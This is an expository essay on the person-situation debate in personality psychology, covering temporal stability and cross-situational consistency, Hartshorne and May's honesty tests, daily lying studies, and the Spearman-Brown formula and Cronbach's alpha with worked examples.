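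The objection is reasonable, but it creates a problem for defenders of broad traits. Students at Carleton had nominated the behaviours, so the list reflected what they ordinarily meant by the word. A psychologist who drops the behaviours that fail to correlate can defend a narrower trait, but the trait that people believe in remains in doubt.

Mischel and Peake also suggested that people believe in general consistency because they notice how stable others are over time and mistake that stability for it. In 1986, Epstein and Teraspulsky examined such beliefs by asking people to estimate how strongly pairs of behaviours went together over a month. They chose pairs for which Newcomb's camp study or the Carleton study had established the real correlation. The estimates and the real correlations were significantly related, so people do have some idea of which behaviours belong together. This gives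 Epstein only limited support, because people could rank the pairs correctly and still overestimate every correlation. The relationship between the estimates and the real correlations doesn't depend on the average level of either.

### Does averaging exaggerate stability?

Another criticism concerned temporal stability, where Epstein's evidence was strongest. Day, Marshall and colleagues (1983), in *Some cautionary notes regarding the use of aggregated scores*, warned that such scores may overstate how stable behaviour is. Epstein rejected the charge in 1986, in a paper called *Does Aggregation Produce Spuriously High Estimates of Behavior Stability?*

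The Spearman-Brown formula supports Epstein on one reading of the question, because it shows that averaging cannot create stability when scores from single days are uncorrelated and their errors are unrelated.

On another reading the warning is sound. If single days correlate at only .10, averages over 50 days correlate at .85. Both figures are correct, but a reader told only that "behaviour is stable at .85" will greatly overestimate how well one day's behaviour predicts another's. Diener and Larsen add that correlations are hard to compare across studies, because most studies average different numbers of occasions and averaging more occasions can by itself produce a larger correlation. The problem is worst for ratings by friends and relatives, since nobody knows how many occasions each rater has in mind.

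They solve this by running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards to estimate what the correlation would have been between two single occasions. This makes results from different numbers of observations comparable.

### Separate estimates of stability and consistency

Diener and Larsen applied this to the six weeks of reports from their Illinois students. To measure stability, they compared each student's average in the first three weeks with the average in the last three. To measure consistency, they chose the most dissimilar situations, such as work and recreation, and compared the averages between them, leaving out occasions when a student was doing both. The table gives some of their results, all corrected for unreliability.

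| What students reported | Stability over three weeks, averages | Stability, single occasions | Consistency between work and recreation, averages | Consistency, single occasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .99 | .87 | .98 | .67 |
| Positive feelings | .95 | .48 | .77 | .11 |
| Negative feelings | .93 | .39 | .81 | .13 |
| Physical activity | .66 | .08 | .54 | .04 |
| Productivity | .71 | .10 | .19 | .01 |
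| Wanting company | .35 | .03 | .01 | .00 |

Averaging raised nearly every figure, but by very different amounts. Positive feelings became stable and consistent. A student's productivity at work did little to predict productivity during recreation, even when averaged over about 28 occasions of each. Students who wanted company while working were no more likely than others to want it while relaxing. The figures also depended on which situations were compared. Physical activity had a consistency of .76 between novel and familiar settings, but only .15 between being with others and being alone.

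These results support broad traits more than the Carleton results do, at least for feelings. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies defined a situation. In the Illinois study, "work" included every kind of work a student did in six weeks, so an average over working hours already combined many narrower settings. Each Carleton measure covered one kind of behaviour, such as attending class. Diener and Larsen also relied on students' self-reports, whereas Mischel and Peake measured conduct.

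Across 32 kinds of response, stability over time and consistency across situations correlated at .81, which went against the sharp line Mischel and Peake drew between them. The feelings and activities that were most stable were usually also the most consistent. Differences in reliability could not explain this, because most of the measures were about equally reliable. Diener and Larsen concluded that stability cannot come entirely from unchanging rewards in the environment, contrary to what Mischel's account would suggest, and that some responses are probably steadier because of something within the person.

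However, the .81 comes from comparing different kinds of response, so it does not mean that any one kind is as consistent as it is stable. Most kinds were somewhat more stable than consistent, and the gap was wide when measured on single occasions, with a stability of .48 and a consistency of .11 for positive feelings. A psychologist who inferred consistency from stability could still be badly wrong, as in the Carleton data, where stability was .65 and consistency was .13.

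Some students were also more consistent than others. Those whose average feelings changed little between company and solitude also tended to change little between work and recreation. Almost all the correlations were above zero, though they varied a good deal between responses, and differences between scores are hard to measure precisely. A single consistency coefficient for a whole group may therefore describe few of its members well.

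### What each side granted

By 1979 Mischel was writing that behavior is substantially stable over time and slightly consistent across situations. He had never claimed that people behave at random. The dispute about consistency narrowed because both sides came to accept that the average correlation between situations is low but above zero. Diener and Larsen found no negative consistency coefficients, and thought it extremely unlikely that the true value was zero, the value Bem had proposed in 1972.

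Epstein argued for averaging because he thought behaviour was highly specific to the situation. The only other remedy he saw was to study events that involve people so deeply that the effect under study outweighs the peculiarities of the setting. Epstein and Mischel therefore agreed more about how people behave from one situation to the next than the titles of their papers suggest.

Diener and Larsen partly agreed with both Epstein and Mischel. As Epstein argued, people differ strongly in their long-term averages on many responses. But high correlations between averages do not make personality any better at explaining what someone does on a particular occasion, which was Mischel's concern.

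They still disagreed about how much a trait word should imply. In 1979 Epstein had written that calling something a trait implies enough stability across situations to make useful statements about a person without specifying the situation. The Carleton composite meets that standard for some uses but not others. A college choosing someone for a year-long post with hundreds of small duties could reasonably prefer the student with the higher total. A lecturer who wanted to know whether that student would be on time for a particular class would do better to look at the attendance record.

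## The middle view: a stable average within wide variation

A student's average behaviour over a semester could be stable, as Epstein claimed, even if her behaviour at any one moment is hard to predict, as Mischel claimed. William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, argued in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) that both claims are correct. He thought each side had already conceded the other's point, so they had no reason to keep arguing.

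### Density distributions

Fleeson records a person's behaviour many times and keeps all the records, not only their average. Participants carry a small computer for a few weeks and use it several times a day to rate their current behaviour from 1 to 7 on five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. A person's *density distribution* for a trait is a graph of how often they gave each rating.

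Two people can have the same average but very different distributions. Suppose both average 4 for extraversion, but one nearly always reports a 3, 4 or 5 while the other often reports a 1 or a 7. "Moderately extraverted" describes the first person at almost any moment but the second only occasionally. Fleeson measures this spread by the standard deviation of each person's ratings around their own average, and compares it with the standard deviation of people's averages around the group's average.

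In 2001 he reported three such studies in *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality*. Students gave about five reports a day for two to three weeks. The typical student regularly showed nearly every level of every trait, and one student's reports varied more than the averages of different students did. Behaviour varied as much as mood, though people usually think of traits as more lasting than moods. Single reports correlated weakly with one another, but students' averages in one week correlated at around .9 with their averages in another.

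A hypothetical example shows how these results fit together. Suppose people's averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each person's reports have a standard deviation of 1.0 around their own average. The variance is then 0.25 between people and 1.00 within each person.

correlation between two single reports = .25 ÷ (.25 + 1.00) = .20

A week of five reports a day gives 35 reports. Averaging them divides the variance within people by 35, which leaves about .03.

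correlation between two weekly averages = .25 ÷ (.25 + .03) = .9, approximately

This is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with the variances written out. It assumes that errors are unrelated, which is only roughly true of reports made a few hours apart.

Later studies confirm that the averages are stable more clearly than they confirm exactly how much people vary. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, weekly averages of experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness correlated at .93 to .96. But differences between people made up 54 to 67 per cent of the variance in these experiences, and 31 to 55 per cent for behaviours. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* puts that share at 48 to 58 per cent for momentary reports of the five traits. People in these studies varied a great deal over time, but not always more than they differed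 from each other.

How much a person varies is fairly stable. Among the older adults, the amount a person's experiences fluctuated in one week correlated at .67 to .82 with the amount they fluctuated in the next. In *Flux, Pulse, and Spin*, Moskowitz and Zuroff had 117 working adults record their social encounters for 20 days, and found that how much a person's agreeable, quarrelsome or submissive behaviour varied was highly stable. Some of the variation has identifiable causes. In Fleeson's 2001 studies, people's extraversion changed with the time of day and the number of others present, and those who reacted most strongly to these cues varied the most.

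### Do averages stay the same because people's weeks do?

Fleeson's early studies are open to the same two objections as Epstein's first study. Participants went about their ordinary lives, so their averages may have been stable only because they kept returning to the same situations.

They also rated themselves, perhaps partly out of habit. Self-ratings could also exaggerate the variation, if people notice changes in their own behaviour that nobody else would see.

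Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, tested both objections. They brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions in controlled situations, and 183 observers rated the participants' behaviour. The averages and other features of each person's distribution remained highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. If averages had been stable only because people lead different lives, that stability should have largely disappeared in the laboratory. The observers' ratings also confirmed the variation, since most of the variance lay within persons.

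This is good evidence that people's averages depend partly on the people themselves. The figure of .80 is lower than the .9 from daily life, but 20 sessions provide fewer occasions to average than several reports a day for weeks, so the gap doesn't measure how much repeated situations contributed to the higher figure. The result also doesn't show that a person's average in a laboratory matches their average at home or at work.

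Repeated situations probably contribute something to consistent behaviour. In *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, Sherman collected descriptions of situations from 202 undergraduates on four occasions over four weeks, and linked consistent behaviour to both personality and the similarity of the situations. But in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people accounted for only 11 to 25 per cent of the variance in how they perceived their situations, about half or less of their share of the variance in behaviour. If behaviour merely followed from the situations people met, we would expect the two shares to be closer.

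### If-then profiles

A density distribution includes every act but leaves out the situation in which it happened. Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright kept track of situations in a study published in 1994, which they carried out at a summer camp for children with behaviour problems. The children were aged 7 to 13, and observers watched each of them for an average of 167 hours over six weeks (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

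Shoda and his colleagues first had to decide what counted as a situation. Earlier studies had mostly used places and activities, such as the dining hall, but other children may tease a boy at one meal and befriend him at the next. So they asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers therefore chose five situations: another child teases or threatens the child, another child approaches in a friendly way, an adult praises the child, an adult warns the child, or an adult punishes the child by excluding them from the group.

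They then expressed each child's behaviour relative to the other children's in the same situation. A score of 0 is the average for that situation, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. This removes differences between situations that most children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised. The five resulting scores form the child's *if-then profile*. For example, if an adult warns a particular child, then he becomes far more aggressive than other children would, but if another child approaches him kindly, then he is gentler than most.

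To test whether such profiles reflected more than chance, the researchers randomly split each child's observations into two halves, drew a profile from each half and correlated the two. This is a correlation across the five situations for one child, whereas temporal stability and cross-situational consistency are correlations across people. It depends only on the shape of the profile, so being aggressive in every situation does not raise a child's correlation. If departures from a child's usual level were only error, the correlations would average zero.

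A child whom Mischel and Shoda call Child 9 was on average more than two standard deviations above the norm for verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below the norm when another child approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached kindly and unremarkable when warned. The two halves of each child's record correlated at .89 for Child 9 and .49 for Child 28. The table gives the averages for all the children.

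| Behaviour | Profile stability, all five situations | Profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

All the figures for five situations were statistically significant. For the three unpleasant situations alone, the figures for whining and friendly talk were not. But the children's aggression and compliance still differed reliably depending on whether they were teased, warned or punished, so the profiles reflect more than a general reaction to unpleasantness.

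A correlation across only five points could easily be luck for any one child, so the evidence rests on averages across children. Those averages are modest, and Mischel accepts that much of the variation across situations is random. Averaging also makes the profiles more reliable, provided it is over occasions within each situation. If a profile based on half the observations has a reliability of .47, the Spearman-Brown formula suggests about .64 for one based on all of them. Moskowitz and Zuroff point out another limit of such comparisons. Both halves came from the same six weeks, so comparing them cannot show whether a child's profile would be the same the following summer.

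The profiles may help explain why people believe in consistency. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the Carleton data and found that average profile stability was near .5 for students who considered themselves consistently conscientious and close to zero for the others. Yet the two groups were about equally inconsistent across situations.

### Two people who lie equally often

Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* shows two campers who were similarly aggressive overall but in very different situations. Honesty could follow the same pattern. For example, Martin and Nora might each have 100 conversations in which a lie would be convenient and lie about equally often, but Martin mainly to avoid blame and Nora mainly to spare people's feelings.

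| Kind of conversation | Number | Martin's lies | Nora's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth would bring blame | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| The truth would hurt someone | 20 | 1 | 18 |
| Other | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 20 |

Martin and Nora both lie in 20 per cent of cases, so their composites are identical. Their density distributions are also identical, since each contains 20 lies and 80 truthful answers. If they kept these habits, their averages would be stable from month to month.

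The predictions for Martin and Nora differ once the situation is known. If a manager asks who lost the keys, and the person she asks is to blame, Martin will lie nine times in ten and Nora one time in twenty. If a friend asks for an opinion on a disappointing novel he has written, the figures are reversed. Someone who knew only the overall rate would do best to predict a truthful answer every time, and would be wrong in 20 conversations out of 100 for either of them. Someone who also knew the profiles would predict a lie from Martin whenever he faced blame and a lie from Nora whenever the truth would hurt the listener, and would be wrong in four.

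Whether two people's averages are equal also depends on the mix of situations. Suppose Martin and Nora both take jobs in which half of these conversations could bring blame, a tenth could hurt someone and the rest are of other kinds. If their habits don't change, Martin will lie in about 46 per cent of cases and Nora in about 12 per cent. An employer who had relied on their equal earlier scores would have seriously underestimated how often Martin would lie, even though both scores were accurate.

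The example is deliberately extreme. If Martin and Nora each lied at nearly the same rate in every kind of conversation, we would learn little from their profiles beyond their averages. Only records of how people behave in several kinds of situation can show which case is closer to the truth. Fleeson's five traits do not include honesty, so daily-life studies of lying are more direct evidence.

### What a stable average leaves unexplained

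On the middle view, a trait word describes only a person's average behaviour. Mischel and Shoda compare such averages to climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only these averages could not explain or forecast changes in the weather.

A stable average also describes behavior rather than causing it. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, hold that trait words only summarize what people have done. A record of many arrogant acts gives grounds for expecting more, but saying "she did it because she is arrogant" would explain nothing. They compare traits to the brittleness of glass. A pane shatters because of its molecular structure, and "brittle" only describes its tendency to shatter. Some philosophers they cite instead identify brittleness with the molecular bonding itself.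 On that view a trait could be a cause, but psychologists would still have to find out what it consists of.

In *Whole trait theory*, Fleeson and Jayawickreme (2015) divide a trait into the density distribution, which describes it, and the mental processes that produce that distribution, which explain it. They accept that researchers still need to identify these processes. Mischel and Shoda propose some candidates: how people interpret a situation, what they expect to happen, what they feel, what they want and what they are able to do. They think one stable system of such processes produces both a person's average level and the if-then profile. Mischel reports that computer simulations of such a system generate both, which shows that the theory could work but not that people's minds work this way.

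The missing explanation matters to anyone who wants to change behaviour as well as predict it. Martin's stable average of 20 per cent doesn't show whether he lies about his mistakes because he fears punishment or because he has done so since childhood and no longer thinks about it. If he fears punishment and his employer stops punishing mistakes, his lies in those 20 conversations might fall from 18 to 1, and his overall rate from 20 per cent to 3. The rate may not change at all if he lies out of habit.

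## Does honesty hold together across situations?

The largest direct test of whether children who are honest in one situation are also honest in others took place in American schools in the 1920s. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, ran the study with money from John D. Rockefeller. They called it the Character Education Inquiry and published the results in three volumes between 1928 and 1930.

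### Hartshorne and May's inquiry

The inquiry had a practical purpose. By the end of the 1920s, most American school systems required some kind of character education (Fairchild, 2006). Teachers generally assumed that a child who learned honesty in the classroom would also be honest at home. May doubted this. In February 1928, two months before the first volume appeared, he told a conference in Chicago that habits are specific and transfer only between situations that share elements. He already had three years of results, but he and Edward Thorndike, who directed the institute where he worked, had also taken this side in an older debate.

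The study was very large for its time. Fairchild reports that 10,865 pupils spent an average of four hours on the tests of deceit. They came from 23 groups, including an orphanage, a village school and several private schools for wealthy families. Most were in the fifth to eighth grades, and their ages ranged from 8 to 16 (Croom, 2014, *Vindicating virtue*). Over five years the researchers gave more than 170,000 tests, or about 16 per pupil.

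Croom counts 33 behavioural tests of honesty, self-control and altruism. Fairchild lists 29 opportunities to cheat and three to steal, plus 14 tests of helpfulness and self-control, so the total depends on what counts as a separate test.

### How the tests worked

Hartshorne and May reviewed more than thirty earlier tests of deception and found only one that came close enough to their criteria to adopt. They wanted tests that felt natural, did not arouse suspicion, put no more strain on a child than ordinary life does, and showed clearly whether the child had cheated.

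In the *peeping test*, children tried to solve a puzzle with their eyes closed. In a version with wooden blocks, a child who didn't look had a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding on each attempt, and a 1 in 4,096 chance of succeeding three times in a row. A child who succeeded all three times had almost certainly peeped, but a child who peeped and still failed would look honest.

For the *duplicating test*, pupils took an ordinary school test, such as a vocabulary test with 120 multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected the papers and secretly copied every answer. In a later lesson, they handed back the originals with an answer key and asked the pupils to mark their own work while the adult in charge paid no attention. The researchers then compared each paper with its copy to count how many answers the child had changed.

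This count measures how much a child cheated, as well as whether they cheated. But it may also depend on ability, because a child who got every answer right the first time has nothing to change. Hartshorne and May found that more intelligent children were more honest, but this may be partly because they had less to gain by cheating on some of the tests.

A third test measured stealing. Each pupil received a box of puzzles that also contained a dime, apparently part of a puzzle that the class had not been asked to solve. The pupils returned their boxes to a large container at the front of the room, so they seemed anonymous. But the researchers had numbered the boxes to match the seating plan and could tell who had kept the dime.

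The researchers also tried to detect copying by giving adjacent pupils two versions of a test that looked the same but had different answers. A pupil who copied would write down answers that were right for the neighbour's version and wrong for their own. But pupils also make mistakes on their own, and even with a seating plan the researchers could seldom be sure who had copied, so they abandoned the method.

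Some of the questions used to measure lying were about whether the children had cheated on the other tests. This links cheating to lying regardless of character, because only a child who has cheated can falsely deny it. The other questions, which let children claim good behaviour they were unlikely to have shown, are a better test of whether cheats are also liars.

### The doctrine of specificity

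The tests correlated weakly. Croom reports an average correlation of about .20 between any two measures of honesty, self-control or altruism. Hartshorne and May concluded that "neither deceit nor honesty are unified character traits". Under their doctrine of specificity, a child's conduct depends mainly on the circumstances, on what the child has learned in similar circumstances, and on how well the child understands what the act implies. They noted that they had measured deception only in certain kinds of situation.

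A low correlation supports only part of this doctrine. In the imaginary school where two tests correlate at .20, half the children cheat on each test, so changing the test changes which children cheat but not how many. To show that circumstances strongly affect cheating, a researcher would have to compare the rates of cheating in different circumstances, and the correlation does not measure those rates.

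Philosophers sceptical about character have sometimes confused inconsistency across situations with the relative influence of situations and people. Croom reports that John Doris attributes variation in behaviour more to situations than to differences between people. Croom also lists Hartshorne and May's study among four that such sceptics mainly rely on. Jesse Prinz uses the study to argue more narrowly that someone who does not steal may still cheat, which makes labels like "honest" hard to apply. The correlation of .20 is good evidence for Prinz's claim but no evidence for Doris's, which requires comparing how much situations and people each contribute to the variation.

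The correlations also do not show that moral teaching fails to transfer, though Fairchild presents this as a finding of the inquiry. If lessons made every child slightly more honest in the classroom, on the playground and at home, the teaching would have transferred, but the correlations would stay the same. Only an experiment comparing children who took the lessons with children who did not could detect the effect. Hartshorne and May did compare members and non-members of organizations that claimed to teach honesty, and found about the same amount of deception in both groups, but they acknowledged that they had done no conclusive experiments.

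Some of Hartshorne and May's other results suggest that different kinds of dishonesty have something in common. Honesty was related to children's social and economic background, and deception ran in families about as strongly as eye colour. Brothers and sisters also share a home and often a school, so this family resemblance does not establish Hartshorne and May's view that children inherit dishonesty. But a background that affects several kinds of cheating must make them correlate to some extent. For example, if family background correlates at .30 with cheating on each of two tests, it contributes .30 × .30, or .09, to the correlation between them.

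### Rushton's rereading

Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley returned to the inquiry in 1983. They accepted that single tests correlated at only about .20, but argued that Hartshorne and May should have paid more attention to groups of tests. A battery of copying tests correlated at .52 with a battery of other tests of classroom cheating, which the three took as a sign of a general trait that single tests had obscured.

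The Spearman-Brown formula shows how little it takes to get from one figure to the other. If all the tests correlate at .20 and each battery contains four of them, the batteries should correlate at

(4 × .20) ÷ (1 + 3 × .20) = .80 ÷ 1.60 = .50

With five tests in each battery, the figure is 1.00 ÷ 1.80, or .56, so anyone who knew the correlation between single tests could have predicted a value near .52. Rushton's figure expresses the same weak relationship between tests on a different scale. It gives someone who thought .20 was too low for a trait of honesty no new reason to change their mind.

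The larger figure would add information if tests within a battery correlated more strongly with one another than with tests in the other battery. For example, if each battery had four tests that correlated with one another at .40, single tests from different batteries would have to correlate at about .29, instead of .20, for the two batteries to correlate at .52. That is a moderate increase, and it would still concern only cheating in the classroom.

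The restriction to classrooms is a more serious problem for a general trait. A child who resists the answer key in one lesson and doesn't peep in another has been honest twice in much the same setting, under similar adults and for a similar reward. The .52 cannot show whether the same child would leave the dime in the box or tell the truth at home. (The "copying" in Rushton's account was probably copying from an answer key, since Hartshorne and May had given up on copying from neighbours.)

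Adding up all the opportunities to cheat would not solve the problem either, because about three-quarters of the total would come from the classroom. Fairchild lists 22 opportunities in classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework. If the 22 classroom measures correlated with one another at .30 but each correlated with a single test of stealing at only .10, their sum would have a reliability of .90 but would correlate with the stealing test at only about .17.

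### Were the scores already averages?

The two sides also disagree about what the .20 refers to. Rushton and his colleagues treat it as a correlation between single tests, which averaging would raise. Mischel and Peake say the measures were already averages over occasions. If they are right, Hartshorne and May had already done much of what Epstein recommended, and consistency across situations was still low.

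The answer affects how strongly different kinds of honesty would correlate if researchers could measure each without error. The table corrects a correlation of .20 for attenuation, assuming both measures are equally reliable.

| Reliability of each measure | Estimated correlation without error |
|---|---|
| .29, as for single observations at Carleton | .69 |
| .50 | .40 |
| .65, as for averages at Carleton | .31 |
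| .80 | .25 |

If Hartshorne and May's honesty tests were as unreliable as single observations at Carleton College, different kinds of honesty could be closely related, and the two researchers would have missed a substantial trait. If the tests were as reliable as averages of the Carleton observations, the relationship would be less than half as strong, and repeating each test many more times would raise the observed correlation to about .31 at most.

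The design of the tests suggests both descriptions are partly right. A single score often combined many chances to misbehave. On the vocabulary test, a child could change up to 120 answers. In a test of self-control, each pupil had a small locked safe on the desk during a long series of written tests. Anyone who could open the safe would get the penny inside, but pupils were not allowed to touch it until the written tests were over. The researchers checked six times whether the dial had moved.

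A score of this kind is more reliable than a single yes-or-no observation. But 120 answers marked in one lesson are not independent, because they share the chance events of that day, such as a quarrel with the teacher. The same is true of cheating tests given in a single afternoon. If a researcher estimated reliability by comparing one half of the answers with the other, the effects of these events would count as part of the child's true score. The reliability estimate would then be too high, and the corrected correlation too low.

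The Carleton figure for single observations is therefore probably too low for such tests, so .69 is an unlikely estimate. Choosing between the lower values is harder without knowing how closely each test's results matched those from the same kind of test on another day. At any of those lower values, the different kinds of honesty overlap but are far from being a single trait.

### Maller, Burton and the general factor

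Other researchers asked whether one shared quality could explain the pattern of correlations in the inquiry's data, rather than whether the average correlation was large. J. B. Maller had worked on the inquiry, studying cooperation and the effect of religious schooling on honesty. In *General and Specific Factors in Character*, Maller (1934) applied Charles Spearman's *tetrad difference* check.

The check takes four tests at a time. If a single common factor produces all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of the strengths of their links with that factor. Suppose four tests have links of .6, .5, .4 and .3.

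correlation of tests 1 and 2 × correlation of tests 3 and 4 = .30 × .12 = .036

correlation of tests 1 and 3 × correlation of tests 2 and 4 = .24 × .15 = .036

If one factor is enough, the difference between the two products is zero. With real data it will seldom be exactly zero, but large differences would mean that one factor was not enough. For example, two tests of peeping might share something that they don't share with tests of stealing.

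According to later accounts, Maller found a common factor in the measures of character, which he interpreted as a readiness to give up an immediate gain for a larger one later. This may not be what people usually mean by honesty. A child might leave the answer key alone out of patience or caution, without caring much about deceiving the teacher. A factor shared by tests of honesty, cooperation and self-control is evidence for some general quality of character, but not specifically for a trait of honesty.

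Passing the tetrad check also doesn't show that the factor is strong. If every correlation between tests is .20, all the tetrad differences are zero, and one common factor explains all the correlations. Each test then correlates about .45 (the square root of .20) with the factor, which accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in that test. The other 80 per cent is error and whatever is peculiar to the test. Hartshorne and May could have accepted a factor of this size and still said that most of a child's conduct on one test was specific to it.

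Roger Burton reanalysed the honesty tests three decades later in *Generality of honesty reconsidered* (1963). Rushton and others who cite him usually report a general factor that accounts for 35 to 40 per cent of the common variance, which is only the variance that the tests share. For example, if the tests shared half of their variance and the general factor made up 40 per cent of that half, it would account for 20 per cent of the variance in a single test.

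Some methods instead express the factor as a percentage of all the variance, including error. On that basis, six tests with an average correlation of .25 would give a general component of 37.5 per cent. Both readings of Burton's figure are compatible with correlations between single tests in the .20s. His analysis therefore supports a general factor but does not show that honesty is much more consistent than Hartshorne and May found.

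Burton concluded that children bring an underlying tendency towards honesty to situations that tempt them. But he agreed with Hartshorne and May in rejecting the all-or-nothing view that some children are honest and others dishonest. Defenders of traits tend to cite him only for the first point.

### Lying in daily life

The school tests covered several situations but tested each child on few separate days. Studies of adults follow the same people for days or months but rarely distinguish one situation from another.

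In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) asked 77 students and 70 people from the local community to write down their lies for a week. The students reported about two lies a day, and the community members about one. These averages describe the groups, and a week of records gives only a rough idea of how stable each person's rate is.

*Unpacking variation in lie prevalence* (Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan, 2022) used much longer records. Its 632 participants reported 116,366 lies over 91 days, again about two a day each on average. About three-quarters of the participants had consistently low rates, and a small number of prolific liars told most of the lies. Stable differences between people accounted for roughly 58 per cent of the variance in daily lies, and day-to-day changes within each person accounted for the other 42 per cent.

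If one day's total correlates with another's at .58, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .91 for a week and .99 for all 91 days. Epstein's claim about averages over time therefore holds very well for reported lying. The result also fits Fleeson's middle view, since people had stable averages but reported more lies on some days than on others. But the variation within people was smaller than the variation between them, unlike in Fleeson's early studies of other traits.

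The prolific liars may produce much of this stability. Imagine 100 people, of whom 95 average one lie a day and five average 20. The variance between people's averages is about 17. If the day-to-day variance within people averages 12, mostly because the heavy liars' totals vary so much, stable differences between people make up 59 per cent of the total variance. That is almost the real figure, yet 95 of the 100 people have the same average. High stability can therefore show that a few people lie far more than the rest, but it doesn't show that the rest differ from one another.

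A count of lies also depends on how much a person talks. Someone who lies in two of 50 daily conversations would appear twice as dishonest as someone who lies in one of five, although their rates of lying are 4 per cent and 20 per cent. Kashy and DePaulo found in 1996 that more sociable people told more lies, which could be partly because they had more opportunities. Lies made up about 7 per cent of all communication among Serota and colleagues' participants, but the stability figures are for the number of lies per day.

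The diaries cannot answer Mischel's question about consistency across situations either. Each day's total combines lies told at home, at work and among friends, so the researchers averaged over occasions and situations at once, as Epstein did with his odd and even days. Martin and Nora would look identical in such a record. The totals also mostly measure white lies, which made up almost 90 per cent of those reported. Someone who rarely lies about liking a friend's cooking could still be willing to deceive an employer about something serious.

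### Recordings and reports of moral behaviour

People who lie a great deal may also lie in their diaries, and honest people may forget small lies or not think of them as lies. Random mistakes like these make daily totals less reliable, but lasting reporting habits make them more consistent from day to day. If two people each tell four lies a day, but one records all four and the other only one, their diaries will show a large, stable difference in honesty that does not exist. Recording more days cannot remove this difference, because the same habits affect every day.

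Some evidence indicates that reports of lying are better than this suggests. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014), in *Being Honest About Dishonesty*, found that people who said they lied often also tended to cheat more in practice. Differences in reported lying are therefore unlikely to come only from habits of reporting. But the correlation does not show that the number of lies a person reports is accurate.

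In *Eavesdropping on character*, Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2016) avoided self-reports by having 186 people wear a small device that recorded short sound clips at intervals over one or two weekends. Listeners coded the recordings for everyday moral behaviours, such as expressing sympathy or gratitude. Differences between people in these behaviours were stable, to about the same degree as differences in their use of prepositions and articles.

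John Doris, one of the researchers, disputes global traits but not local ones. The result does not contradict his view, because the recordings, like the diaries, average over occasions and over whatever situations people meet. The recordings are also weak evidence on honesty, because a listener can hear someone say thank you but usually cannot tell from a few seconds of conversation whether a statement is a lie.

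Meindl, Jayawickreme, Fleeson and colleagues (2015) studied morality more broadly in *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view*, using Fleeson's approach of collecting repeated reports from daily life. They found consistent individual differences in moral behaviour and thought, which extends the middle view from traits such as extraversion to morality. However, the study relies on people's descriptions of their own conduct, and a composite of several moral qualities could be stable even if honesty contributed little to it.

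No one has yet done a study of honesty like the one at Carleton College. Researchers could give the same adults repeated opportunities, on several different days, to keep extra change, misreport a score in a game, exaggerate an expense claim and deny a mistake. The results would separate the part of a person's honesty that appears in all four situations from the part that is stable but confined to one. The school tests and the diaries leave the relative size of those two parts uncertain. With a correlation of .20 between measures, the general part could account for as much as 69 per cent of the stable differences or as little as 25 per cent, depending on how reliable the measures are, which is still disputed.

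## What a reliable average shows, and what it does not

Suppose such a study gave people hundreds of opportunities to be dishonest, and the total score had a reliability of .90. That would mean 90% of the variance in the totals reflects real differences between people. It would not show that honesty is a single trait, because those differences could be of one kind or of several unrelated kinds.

Reliability also depends on how many items researchers add up. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 441 items with an average correlation of only .02 give a reliability of .90. As long as the average correlation is positive, researchers can bring reliability as close to 1 as they like by adding more items of the same sort. Adding items doesn't make the trait more unified, just as a gallon of homogenized milk is no more homogeneous than a quart, a comparison Cronbach (1951) made in *Coefficient Alpha and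 the Internal Structure of Tests*.

### Cronbach's alpha

Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, gave his name to the measure of reliability that psychologists report most often. *Cronbach's alpha* is useful when researchers have tested people only once. For *k* items,

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total)

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on others, the variance of the total exceeds that sum, and alpha rises. The factor k ÷ (k − 1) makes alpha equal 1 when the items are copies of one another.

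When the items have equal variances, alpha is the same as the Spearman-Brown formula with the average inter-item correlation as *r*. The reliability of .74 for the sum of the 19 Carleton measures is therefore an alpha. Cronbach showed that alpha is also the average of the split-half reliabilities from all possible ways of dividing the items in half. He interpreted it as the expected correlation between two tests whose items are drawn at random from the same pool. Under this interpretation, the pool can contain more than one kind of item.

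Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, shows that a scale's alpha should be judged together with its length. An alpha of .80 means an average correlation of .57 between items if there are three of them, but only .28 if there are ten. Many researchers nevertheless accept a scale if its alpha is above .70, without considering how many items it has.

### Forty tests of two unrelated traits

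Suppose a school gives its pupils 40 honesty tests, 20 on cheating in class and 20 on lying to parents. Each test has a variance of 1. Any two tests of the same kind correlate at .30, and any cheating test correlates at zero with any lying test.

The 40 tests form 780 pairs, of which 380 are of the same kind and 400 are mixed.

average correlation = (380 × .30 + 400 × 0) ÷ 780 = .146

alpha = (40 × .146) ÷ (1 + 39 × .146) = .87

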